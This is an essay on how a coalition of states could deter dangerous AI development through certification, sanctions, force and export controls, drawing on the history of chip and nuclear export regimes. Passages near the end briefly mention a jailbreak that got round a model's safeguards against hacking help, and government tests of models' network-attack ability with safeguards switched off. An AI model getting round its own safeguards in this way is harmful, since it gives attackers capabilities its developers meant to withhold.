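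Each step corresponds to a red line in the agreement, and all members would act together when a state crossed it. Scher and colleagues leave much more to the judgement of individual members. Fixing the response in advance makes it harder for a target to believe that it will get away with a breach, or to persuade one member to delay. It also makes mistakes harder to correct. If members misread an intelligence report, the embargo would start automatically. A target that knew the lines could also stop just short of each one while it stocked up on whatever the next step would deny it.

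### Admitting only certified AI services

Chip bans try to keep outsiders from building dangerous AI, whereas import rules make such AI harder to sell. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) propose in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that democracies close their markets to AI services without a safety certificate. They think controls on compute have delayed the problem but will become less effective as algorithms improve. Outsiders will still want access to a large market when chips no longer give the coalition much power.

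Members would first agree on standards for AI services. Providers would then attach tamper-evident cryptographic records to their services, showing which version of a model ran and what it did. A buyer or border authority could check these records without trusting the provider's government. Members would probably have to enforce the rule through cloud platforms, app stores and payment companies, since AI services don't pass through a port.

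An AI company could escape the penalty by improving its own conduct, whatever its rivals or its government did, which a factory could not do under the carbon border taxes that Farrokhi and Lashkaripour modelled. But the rule would still not cover models that a country produces for its own use, so a company could sell a well-tested model abroad and train another recklessly at home. The coalition would therefore need to certify the developer and all its large training runs, which would again require inspectors in the outsider's data centres.

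Certification also requires reliable testers, and Catalini and colleagues predict these will be scarce. In their model, the cost of getting AI to do a task falls faster than the cost of having an expert check the result. They warn against using AI systems to do the checking, because systems built in similar ways tend to miss the same errors. Uncertified open-weight models are another gap, since anybody in a member country could already have downloaded them.

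National laws may not fit a common certificate either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes places that permit some AI practices under conditions from places, including France, Germany, Chile and Singapore, that only ban them outright. Certification is a form of conditional permission, so the second group would need a new kind of legal provision for it. This is possible, as the Dubai International Financial Centre showed in 2026 when it added a certification scheme to prohibitions it had issued three years earlier.

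The European Union already has much of the legal power that an import rule would need. The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. If the European Commission has serious and well-founded concerns about a systemic risk, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider risks a fine if it ignores such a request or refuses to let the Commission evaluate its model.

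For a large company, losing the European market would usually be worse than the fine. A provider with worldwide revenue of $40 billion, a quarter of it from Europe, would risk a fine of up to $1.2 billion. If it had to withdraw all its models from Europe, it would lose $10 billion in a year. Withdrawal would also hurt European customers, who would have to find another supplier, and a developer with no European sales would have no revenue there to lose.

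### What deterrence requires

Every one of these schemes assumes that a state will keep the rules if the penalty for breaking them is greater than the gain. That is true only if members really impose the penalty, the target cannot replace what it loses, and compliance brings the penalty to an end. Suppose that members can see the breach, so that detection is not in doubt. The threat then deters if

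*r*·(1 − *s*)·(1 − *u*)·*F* > *G*

As before, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain. *r* is the probability that members carry out the threat, *s* is the share of the loss the target can make up elsewhere, and *u* is the probability that the penalty would continue even if the target complied.

With the earlier penalty of 30 and gain of 10, the left-hand side is 13.4 if *r* is 0.8, *s* is 0.3 and *u* is 0.2, so the threat works. If the target finds substitutes for half of its loss, *s* rises to 0.5, the left-hand side falls to 9.6 and the threat fails. None of these three weaknesses would have made the threat fail on its own.

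Members are most likely to carry out a threat if doing so also helps them in some other way. Catalini and colleagues represent a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how strongly the two compete. If ψ is 0.8, a chip ban that lowers the rival's capability by 10 raises the imposing state's security by 8, which might easily outweigh the harm to its own industry. A supplier country with no part in the rivalry has a ψ near zero, so it would lose sales and gain almost no security. American enthusiasm for chip bans is therefore a poor guide to what the Netherlands or South Korea would do. That enthusiasm also gives the target reason to suspect that its rival wants the ban for advantage and would keep it whatever the target did.

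The American grain embargo of 1980 was weakened by unwilling members and alternative suppliers. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter stopped the sale of 17 million tons of grain to the Soviet Union. Argentina and other exporters supplied much of the grain it needed. American farmers were furious, and President Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

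Chips are harder to replace than grain, but banning their sale does not by itself stop an outsider from getting them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls depend on somebody being able to check how chips are used after sale, detect smuggling through third countries, and prevent banned users from renting equivalent computing power. The controls themselves do not provide these abilities.

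The quality of substitutes for AI services is easier to measure. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with leading closed models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. In a test of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed about 20 times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have seen a smaller difference. A country cut off from American services in 2026 would therefore have had a fair substitute for many purposes, though not for the most demanding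 ones.

Iran's experience shows why a target may doubt that compliance will end a penalty. In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN, the United States and the European Union lifted most of the related sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States nevertheless left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. A year later, Iran began to exceed the limits.

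AI makes this problem worse because nobody can prove that a state has deleted every copy of a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues address this by letting a target end a Protective Action if it verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips. Inspectors can confirm this much more easily than deletion, but the target gives up far more than it would by promising to stop.

### How often sanctions have worked

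*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) contains the most widely cited count of successful sanctions. It rated each episode from 1 to 4 for how far the target gave way and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, and counted the episode as a success if the two ratings multiplied to at least 9. By this test, sanctions succeeded in 34 per cent of 204 episodes between 1914 and 2000. The rate was 51 per cent when the goal was a modest change of policy and about 30 per cent when it was a major one. Giving up frontier AI would be a major change.

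In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined an earlier edition that counted 40 sanctions successes in 115 cases. He accepted only five, about 4 per cent of all cases. Of the other 35, he found that 18 were settled by force, eight ended without the target conceding, six were ordinary trade disputes and three were too unclear to judge.

The two counts measure different things. Pape asked whether sanctions could achieve major political goals in place of force, and his figure suggests that they rarely do. Hufbauer and his colleagues also counted sanctions as successful when they had helped alongside other pressure. Their higher figure is the better guide to the MIRI draft, in which sabotage and military action back up the sanctions. Pape's figure is the better guide for a coalition that wanted to rule out force.

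Both counts may underestimate the effect of threats. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, found that many disputes ended in concessions before anyone imposed sanctions. If governments look ahead, those willing to give way will tend to do so before sanctions hurt them, and most sanctions that go ahead will be against targets that have already decided to resist. A coalition's most successful penalties might therefore be ones it threatened but never imposed. But Drezner studied American disputes over trade, labour and the environment, where the target could concede without risking its survival.

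Hufbauer and his colleagues also found that sanctions worked better against friendly states than hostile ones and that autocracies were hard to coerce. They advised governments to impose the full penalty at once, because gradual pressure gives the target time to adapt. This advice counts against both ladders, which start with mild penalties and escalate. The argument for gradual steps is that they give a target several chances to reconsider and do less damage if the accusation was wrong.

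### Retaliation against the weakest member

A target can retaliate against one member instead of fighting the whole coalition. When Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under its own name in 2021, China blocked Lithuanian goods and pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. The rest of the European Union (EU) suffered much less. The EU brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) but suspended it two years later.

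The earlier ten-state example shows how this could break up a coalition. Suppose nine states have joined and each imposes a penalty of 0.5 on the outsider. A member gets 5.5 by staying in and would get 4 by leaving. The outsider can therefore drive out one member by threatening it with a loss of more than 1.5, provided the outsider promises to spare any member that leaves. Each departure weakens the penalties on whoever leaves next, so the outsider could drive out a second member with a threat of just over 1 and a third with a threat of just over 0.5. The six states left would then be indifferent between staying and leaving, so any further pressure would be enough to make one leave.

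Compensation would be cheap by comparison. If the first member under attack lost 2, the other eight could cover the loss by paying 0.25 each. The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, applies a similar idea by letting the whole union respond with trade restrictions when another country tries to coerce one of its members.

Middle powers would be particularly exposed to such threats. Severe penalties for leaving might keep members in, but may also deter frightened states from joining. The agreement's designers also hope that governments convinced of the danger from ASI would resist such pressure. MIRI expects the cost of monitoring outsiders to make small countries hesitate too, and suggests that the founders cover most of it in the early years.

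### A state that expects to win

Trade penalties assume that the target will still be subject to them after it has succeeded. A state that came to dominate the others would escape them, so it would pay the penalty only if it failed. If *p* is its chance of success and *V* the value of winning, racing is worthwhile unless

*F* > *p*·*V* / (1 − *p*)

To deter a developer from pursuing a prize worth 1,000, the penalty has to exceed 250 if the chance of success is 20 per cent, 1,000 if it is 50 per cent and 4,000 if it is 80 per cent. The same threat therefore deters less as the chance of success rises, and the danger rises with it. It fails altogether against leaders who think like Deudney and Singh, whom *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes as comparing the powers of an ASI to those of a god.

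Denying chips and sabotaging data centres differ from other penalties because they also lower *p*, the chance of success. If they cut it from 50 to 20 per cent, the penalty needed in the example falls from 1,000 to 250. They are therefore the only measures likely to matter against a state that will accept any economic loss. MIRI presents North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can deal with dangerous programmes, but severe sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, as Scher and colleagues concede.

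Sabotage has a mixed record too. The computer worm Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli weapon, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but Iran later installed more. Within days of the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with international inspectors. A coalition that bombed a data centre might likewise delay an AI programme but lose its best way to monitor later work.

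Pressure can also make its target act sooner. In 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil, most of which had come from America. Japan had about two years of reserves. Its leaders could give up their conquests in China or seize the oil fields of South-East Asia while they still had fuel, and in December they went to war. A chip ban creates a similar deadline, because an outsider's stock of chips shrinks over time. If its leaders think they are close to ASI, they may put everything into one last training run. MIRI acknowledges that a state might try this, and that members with their own hardware might then leave the agreement and join the race if they doubted that anyone could stop that state.

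Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, hope that the threat of sabotage will keep rivals from trying to pull ahead in AI. They point out that satellites could easily spot a huge national AI project and that the site would be open to attack, so a government could not expect its rivals to do nothing. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, responded that the scheme would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

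A state under threat could also hide its work or strike first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that adversaries may be tempted to start a preventive conflict if they fear that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. It considers how the United States could calm that fear, for example by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern its models. If a coalition's founders accepted visible limits like this, they would have a better chance of persuading a rival that a penalty was about safety.

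### Disputed legal grounds

Each kind of penalty needs a different legal justification, and MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* warns that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

WTO rules generally forbid members to ban imports from one another or to single out one member's goods. The security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows a state to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests, in cases that include supplies to foreign armed forces and emergencies in international relations. The United States maintains that each state may judge for itself when the exception applies. In 2019, a WTO panel ruling on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could examine whether an emergency existed. In 2022, panels rejected the American argument that national security justified its steel tariffs,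 and the United States refused to accept the rulings. A losing state can also block a ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019.

A coalition might also be able to justify penalties under the WTO's exceptions for health and the environment. Mavroidis and Tarr, in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, argue that members of a climate club could lawfully put a surcharge of up to 10 per cent on outsiders' goods. They prefer this to Nordhaus's plan to amend WTO law, because the two amendments that have passed took about twenty years. Their case relies partly on an exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources. AI is not such a resource, so an AI coalition would have to use the exception for protecting human life and health, which is stricter because it requires the measure to be necessary. Since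 most AI crosses borders as a service, the coalition would also have to use the similar exception in the agreement on services.

Mavroidis and Tarr explain that, under past rulings, discrimination must be reasonably connected to its aim, and a state must admit imports from countries that achieve the same aim by other means. A ban on uncertified AI services could meet these conditions if members recognised equally strict foreign tests. A tariff on an outsider's shoes and furniture would be much harder to connect with AI safety. Mavroidis and Tarr admit that even their climate plan raises unsettled questions.

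Countermeasures are acts that would normally be illegal but that a state may take in response to another state's illegal act. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, they must be proportionate, must not involve force and must stop when the offender complies. A coalition member injured by another member's breach could take countermeasures, but it is disputed whether states that have suffered no particular injury may do so. Countermeasures are of little help against a country outside the coalition, because it has broken no promise, unless members could show that it had violated a general duty, such as the duty not to let its territory be used to harm other states. Members could still take unfriendly but legal steps, such as ending aid or refusing visas.

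Force is the hardest penalty to justify. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act against an imminent attack if the need is instant and overwhelming and leaves no choice of means, a standard that goes back to an 1837 incident between Britain and the United States. A training run that might produce a dangerous system in a year's time falls far short of that standard. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from building a weapon, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

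Members of a coalition could agree to call dangerous AI research an armed attack, but the agreement would bind only them. They might consent in advance to strikes on their own data centres, though a court could doubt whether that consent still held after a state withdrew. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions the UN imposed on North Korea in 2006, three years after it announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those sanctions relied on the Security Council's powers over every UN member, so they did not depend on the treaty. The council could authorise action against a reckless AI project in the same way, but any of the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could veto it.

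## What export-control regimes have managed to enforce

Governments have coordinated one of these penalties, the denial of strategic goods, since the early Cold War. Their record includes the AI chip controls that most coalition proposals depend on, and it shows how far states will go to enforce a shared control list against one another's companies.

### Three groups of suppliers

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was a group of Western states that kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc until it dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear equipment and materials, and began meeting in 1975, the year after India's nuclear explosion. SIPRI, an arms and conflict research institute in Stockholm, describes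 the present groups as informal. Members agree on lists and guidelines by consensus, and each state applies them through its own law.

| | CoCom, 1949–1994 | Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 at the end: the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and Australia | 42, including Russia but not China | 48, including Russia and China |
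| Who decides what goes on the list | All members, unanimously | All members, by consensus | All members, by consensus |
| Who decides on a particular sale | All members, if the item is on the list | The exporting state | The exporting state, within common guidelines |
| What members tell each other | Requests to sell listed items | Arms sales, and refusals to export listed goods | Refusals, with consultation before another member makes the same sale |
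| Penalty for a member that sells anyway | None | None | None |

CoCom was the strictest of the three, because a single objection could stop another member's sale. But it had no way to punish a member that ignored an objection, and the other two have none either. In 2001 Russia shipped uranium fuel to an Indian power station after most other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had objected that this broke the guidelines, and Russia remained a member.

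CoCom's enforcer in practice was the United States, which supplied its allies with aid, protection and their largest foreign market. A 1951 American law let the president cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents usually made exceptions.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules began in April 1981, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four machines for cutting ship propellers, at a total price of $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*. CoCom's rules banned their sale to the Soviet Union, and they could make submarine propellers smoother and therefore quieter.

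Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Kongsberg and Toshiba Machine altered the machines to a lower standard before shipping them. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model, which CoCom allowed, for use in a civilian plant. In 1984 it also sent the buyers propeller-cutting software without a licence.

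CoCom learned of Toshiba Machine's sale from a whistleblower. In December 1985 a former employee of a Japanese trading house wrote to the committee's chair, according to the chronology in TIMEWELL's *Export control violation case studies*. The Japanese ministry investigated and reported three months later that it had no clear grounds for suspicion. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, an inquiry that Toshiba later commissioned described stifled whistleblowers and burned records. The inquiry also found that Toshiba Machine's top management had authorised the sale.

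The United States raised the matter with Japan in December 1986. Norway admitted violations early the next year, and Japan did so by July, after "several months of foot-dragging", according to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*. By then it was too late under Japanese law to prosecute anyone for exporting the machines, so the criminal case concerned only the software.

| Who paid | Penalty | Who imposed it |
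|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine | One-year ban on exports to the communist bloc | Japan's trade ministry |
| Toshiba Machine | Fine of 2 million yen, then about $16,000 | A Tokyo court |
| Two of its executives | Suspended prison sentences | A Tokyo court |
| Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary | Three-year ban on sales to the United States | The US Congress |
| The two parent companies | Three-year ban on US government contracts | The US Congress |

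Toshiba's chairman and president also resigned. The fine was less than a thousandth of the contract's value, too small to deter anyone. The threat to Toshiba's American business was far larger, and it also pushed governments to act. According to a US government statement in the CIA archive, Japan and Norway had lacked adequate penalties and had since strengthened their laws. Congress built on this effect with a later provision of the U.S. Code, which requires the president to exempt a foreign offender's parent company from penalties if the parent did not knowingly take part and its government had an effective system of export controls. This gave large companies a reason to want strict enforcement at home.

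Congress singled out the two firms in the original scandal for punishment, although Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years (Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*). It is also unclear how much harm the two firms did, because American officials contradicted one another about whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*).

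The Toshiba case suggests that an AI coalition could enforce weak formal rules if one member were powerful enough and willing to punish the others' companies. Under the MIRI draft, no member could punish the United States or China as Congress punished Toshiba.

### Rivals with a veto

CoCom's members all regarded the Soviet Union as an adversary and gave it no vote on what they could sell. CoCom's successor, Wassenaar, includes Russia, which has vetoed additions to the control lists of both Wassenaar and the Nuclear Suppliers Group since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Members can also block other countries from joining. China, which joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, has kept India out of it, and China's own applications to Wassenaar and two other regimes stalled because existing members distrusted its record on weapons proliferation.

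Reaching consensus would be slow even among friendly countries. Wassenaar members take an average of three years to agree on a new or revised control, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The United States issued its first rules on AI chips and two major revisions in less time.

In 2024 the United States and several allies used their own laws to adopt controls that Russia had blocked in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an approach known as "Wassenaar Minus One". CSIS wants to build on this with smaller groups that can decide quickly. SIPRI would rather preserve the old regimes and reconsider China's applications to join. It points out that many non-members also use the regimes' control lists, and that states used Wassenaar to discuss controls on semiconductors and quantum computers that they later adopted separately.

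Whether an export-control group should include a rival such as China depends on who makes the goods. At present a small group of American allies can deny the most advanced chips to almost anybody. If China began exporting comparable chips, the group could no longer do this without China's cooperation, but admitting China would let it veto the group's decisions.

### American reach over foreign-made goods

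On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised these rules. The controls were unilateral and went well beyond the lists agreed under the multilateral Wassenaar Arrangement.

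Taiwanese factories make the chips, so a ban covering only exports from the United States would have achieved little. The United States therefore relied on the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to a product made abroad if certain American technology, software or equipment went into making it. TSMC's factories use American tools, so TSMC needs an American licence to send a restricted chip to China, even if no part of the chip has ever been in the United States.

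The same rule gave Washington leverage over its allies. CSIS reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security claimed authority over ASML's lithography machines until the Dutch government introduced comparable controls. Japan began restricting 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and Dutch licensing rules followed that September. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) widened US claims again but exempted equipment exported from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

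This kind of pressure has failed before. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology to build a Soviet gas pipeline, but their governments told them to honour their contracts and he gave up within months. The Netherlands and Japan have been more cooperative over chips, but their controls have a large gap. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese chip factories, while the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are not. The equipment needs regular maintenance, so the two companies help sustain the factories that the controls are meant to hold back.

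### The country tiers of 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week in January 2025, would have controlled AI chip exports worldwide by dividing countries into three tiers. It would have let the United States' 18 closest partners buy chips almost freely and blocked almost all sales to China, Russia and other adversaries. Every other country, including EU members such as Poland, would have been limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s over three years, though individual data-centre operators could have exceeded that limit if they met security conditions. The rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

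This control came closest of the American ones to what a coalition would offer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes its purpose as giving access to companies and countries "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". But the conditions mainly concerned theft and diversion. Operators had to secure their buildings and networks and screen their customers. They did not have to test models for dangerous abilities, and the control did not restrict reckless development in favoured countries.

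The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it. The formal repeal in November 2026 ended both the country tiers and the control on weights, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). So nobody knows whether the limits would have led middle-tier countries to improve their security or to buy from China.

### Controls traded for other things

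The new administration also began to bargain with export controls. In 2025 China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The United States in turn withheld chip-design software, aircraft equipment and ethane, an ingredient of plastics. In June both sides eased their restrictions, and Nvidia could again seek licences for a weaker AI chip, the H20. In September the United States extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of companies already on its lists, and two weeks later China announced its own controls over foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths. Both then suspended these measures for a year. Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the American suspension to end on 9 November 2026.

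CSIS argues that this trading has damaged the credibility of American controls. An ally that bans its own exports for security reasons may see Washington give up the ban in return for a trade concession. China has also shown that it can hurt a single ally. It restricted exports to Japan in January 2026 after a dispute over Taiwan, and its rare-earth shipments there fell by 78 per cent in the first two months.

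In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip, if the US government received a 25 per cent fee. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced an assumption that it would refuse a licence with a review of each case. To qualify, an exporter must certify that

- sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that they need;
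- it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as to the United States;
- the buyer will keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will confirm what the chips can do.

None of these conditions concerns what the buyer trains or how carefully it does so. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), between December and May the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips companies had requested, and nearly a third of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as having military links. An American official said in July that very few had arrived. Nvidia later stopped the sales.

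### Rented chips and unreliable partners

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could rent them in Malaysia. A US rule issued on 16 November requires a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese-owned companies, or those from other embargoed countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together and also covers companies elsewhere that train models on a Chinese customer's behalf.

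The threshold still leaves room for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, which both draft agreements discussed earlier would ban. The 750 chips could complete it in about 40 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

The rule had some immediate effects. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reported that Samsung and TSMC halted certain shipments to Chinese customers while waiting for licences, and that the Chinese company Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips. But in the six months to May, the same department had approved direct sales to China of more than 1,000 times the number of chips that a data centre can offer without a licence under the new threshold.

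Advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now also need a licence, unless the user is an American company. The Commerce Department will consider how well each country controls its own exports and helps with enforcement. It may restrict imports from states that tolerate evasion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. A safety coalition would need this kind of penalty on third countries, though the US rules reward countries for helping to keep chips from China.

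Singapore's place on that list shows that membership of Pax Silica guarantees little. Singapore was among the first states to sign the partnership's declaration in December 2025, along with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Israel, but it was still treated as a smuggling risk eleven months later. The declaration promises cooperation on minerals, chips, energy and data centres. It is a statement of intent, with no inspectors, common control list or penalties for members that fail to keep its promises.

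### The MATCH and OVERWATCH bills

Congress has tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. In early December 2026 its leaders agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. None of the three was yet law when Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that changes to them had been minimal.

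The MATCH Act is aimed at allies as much as at China. As introduced in April, it would ban exports to China of an important class of lithography machine and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which the United States would impose its own on their companies. The original bill would have forbidden companies to service restricted machines, but the later version allows it with American permission.

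The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against renting them abroad. In January, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a version that would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

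The **Chip Security Act** would make the Commerce Department require tracking of exported chips. Nvidia and other companies had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In early December, after senators had questioned Nvidia's chief executive about smuggling, the company announced that certain foreign customers would have to install its tracking software. A coalition could use the tracking records to check whether its members were keeping their promises, so this may be the most useful of the three bills for safety.

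### Smuggling and Chinese computing power

AI chip smuggling is hidden, so estimates of its scale vary widely. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

One disputed case could raise estimates of chip smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). At the 2025 price of an H100, that would pay for about 150,000 chips, more than the middle estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Megaspeed denies sending any to China. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), American officials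 opened an investigation in 2024 and inspected a site in Singapore in June 2025, and the Justice Department now leads the criminal case. If investigators need years to establish where one company's chips went, a coalition should not expect export records alone to show whether a state is hiding a training run.

The effect on China's total computing power is also uncertain. A 2025 survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the AI supercomputers surveyed and China about 15 per cent. The survey covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reason not to disclose restricted chips. American companies also spend much more on data centres, so China would probably have had less computing power than the United States even without controls.

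The controls appear to have had modest success if their aim was to keep Chinese models far behind. In November 2026, a group of US senators cited estimates that Chinese frontier AI trails by six to nine months. The controls may have lengthened that lag, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Efficient algorithms, rented chips and smuggling all help to narrow it. The controls have also encouraged China to replace what it cannot reliably buy. When the United States briefly cut off China's access to chip-design software in 2025, Beijing moved money to local suppliers, and CSIS says Beijing's sense of urgency outlasted the ban.

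Even so, the controls have probably made large training runs more expensive in China. Chinese companies are unlikely to have asked for 3.4 million chips in six months if they already had enough, though some may have asked for more than they needed because they expected refusals.

### A control on a model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and led the company to switch both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

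Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain hacking tasks. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, which it did not think justified withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Two days earlier, it had called for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* noted. Relations between the two were already bad because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

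The order took effect far faster than a chip ban could. Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled, so it could withdraw them the same day, whereas a chip that has left the country keeps working.

The US export control directive to Anthropic was badly designed as a safety rule because it restricted access by nationality, and an American could exploit a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not made the order public, so other developers could not learn what would trigger a similar one. The government withdrew it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026). The penalty lasted only eighteen days, and without a published standard it gave other companies no reason to improve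 their safeguards in any particular way.

### Denying a rival or changing its conduct

SIPRI distinguishes export controls from trade sanctions. Export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and are meant to stop dangerous goods from spreading, while sanctions single out a target to make it change its behaviour. The chip controls fit neither description well, because they single out China without specifying what it should change. The bureau's rule on the H200 refers to maintaining the United States' "technological superiority", an aim that better Chinese safety practices would not serve.

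A coalition on AI safety needs penalties that end when the target complies. The table shows what access depends on under each American measure.

| Measure | What access depends on | Does safer AI development help? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rules since 2022 | Where the buyer and its owners are based | No |
| AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Country tier and protection against theft | Only through better security |
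| H200 licences | American supply, sales limits and customer checks | No |
| Order to Anthropic | Users' nationality | Possibly, but without a published standard |
| November 2026 rule | Customers' ownership and the host country's help with enforcement | No |
| MATCH and OVERWATCH bills | Destination and the quality of the equipment or chip | No |

No American chip control now in force depends on how safely the buyer develops AI. A Chinese laboratory faces the same restrictions however strict its testing, and even a careless laboratory in a favoured country can buy as many chips as it can afford.

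Making the controls permanent would strengthen denial but weaken persuasion. In the earlier example, an expected penalty of 13.4 was enough to deter a breach worth 10. Suppose Congress writes the penalty into law, so that it is certain to apply. The target now sees a 90 per cent chance, instead of 20 per cent, that the penalty would stay in place whatever it did. The expected penalty for a breach, beyond what the target would suffer anyway, falls to 2.1.

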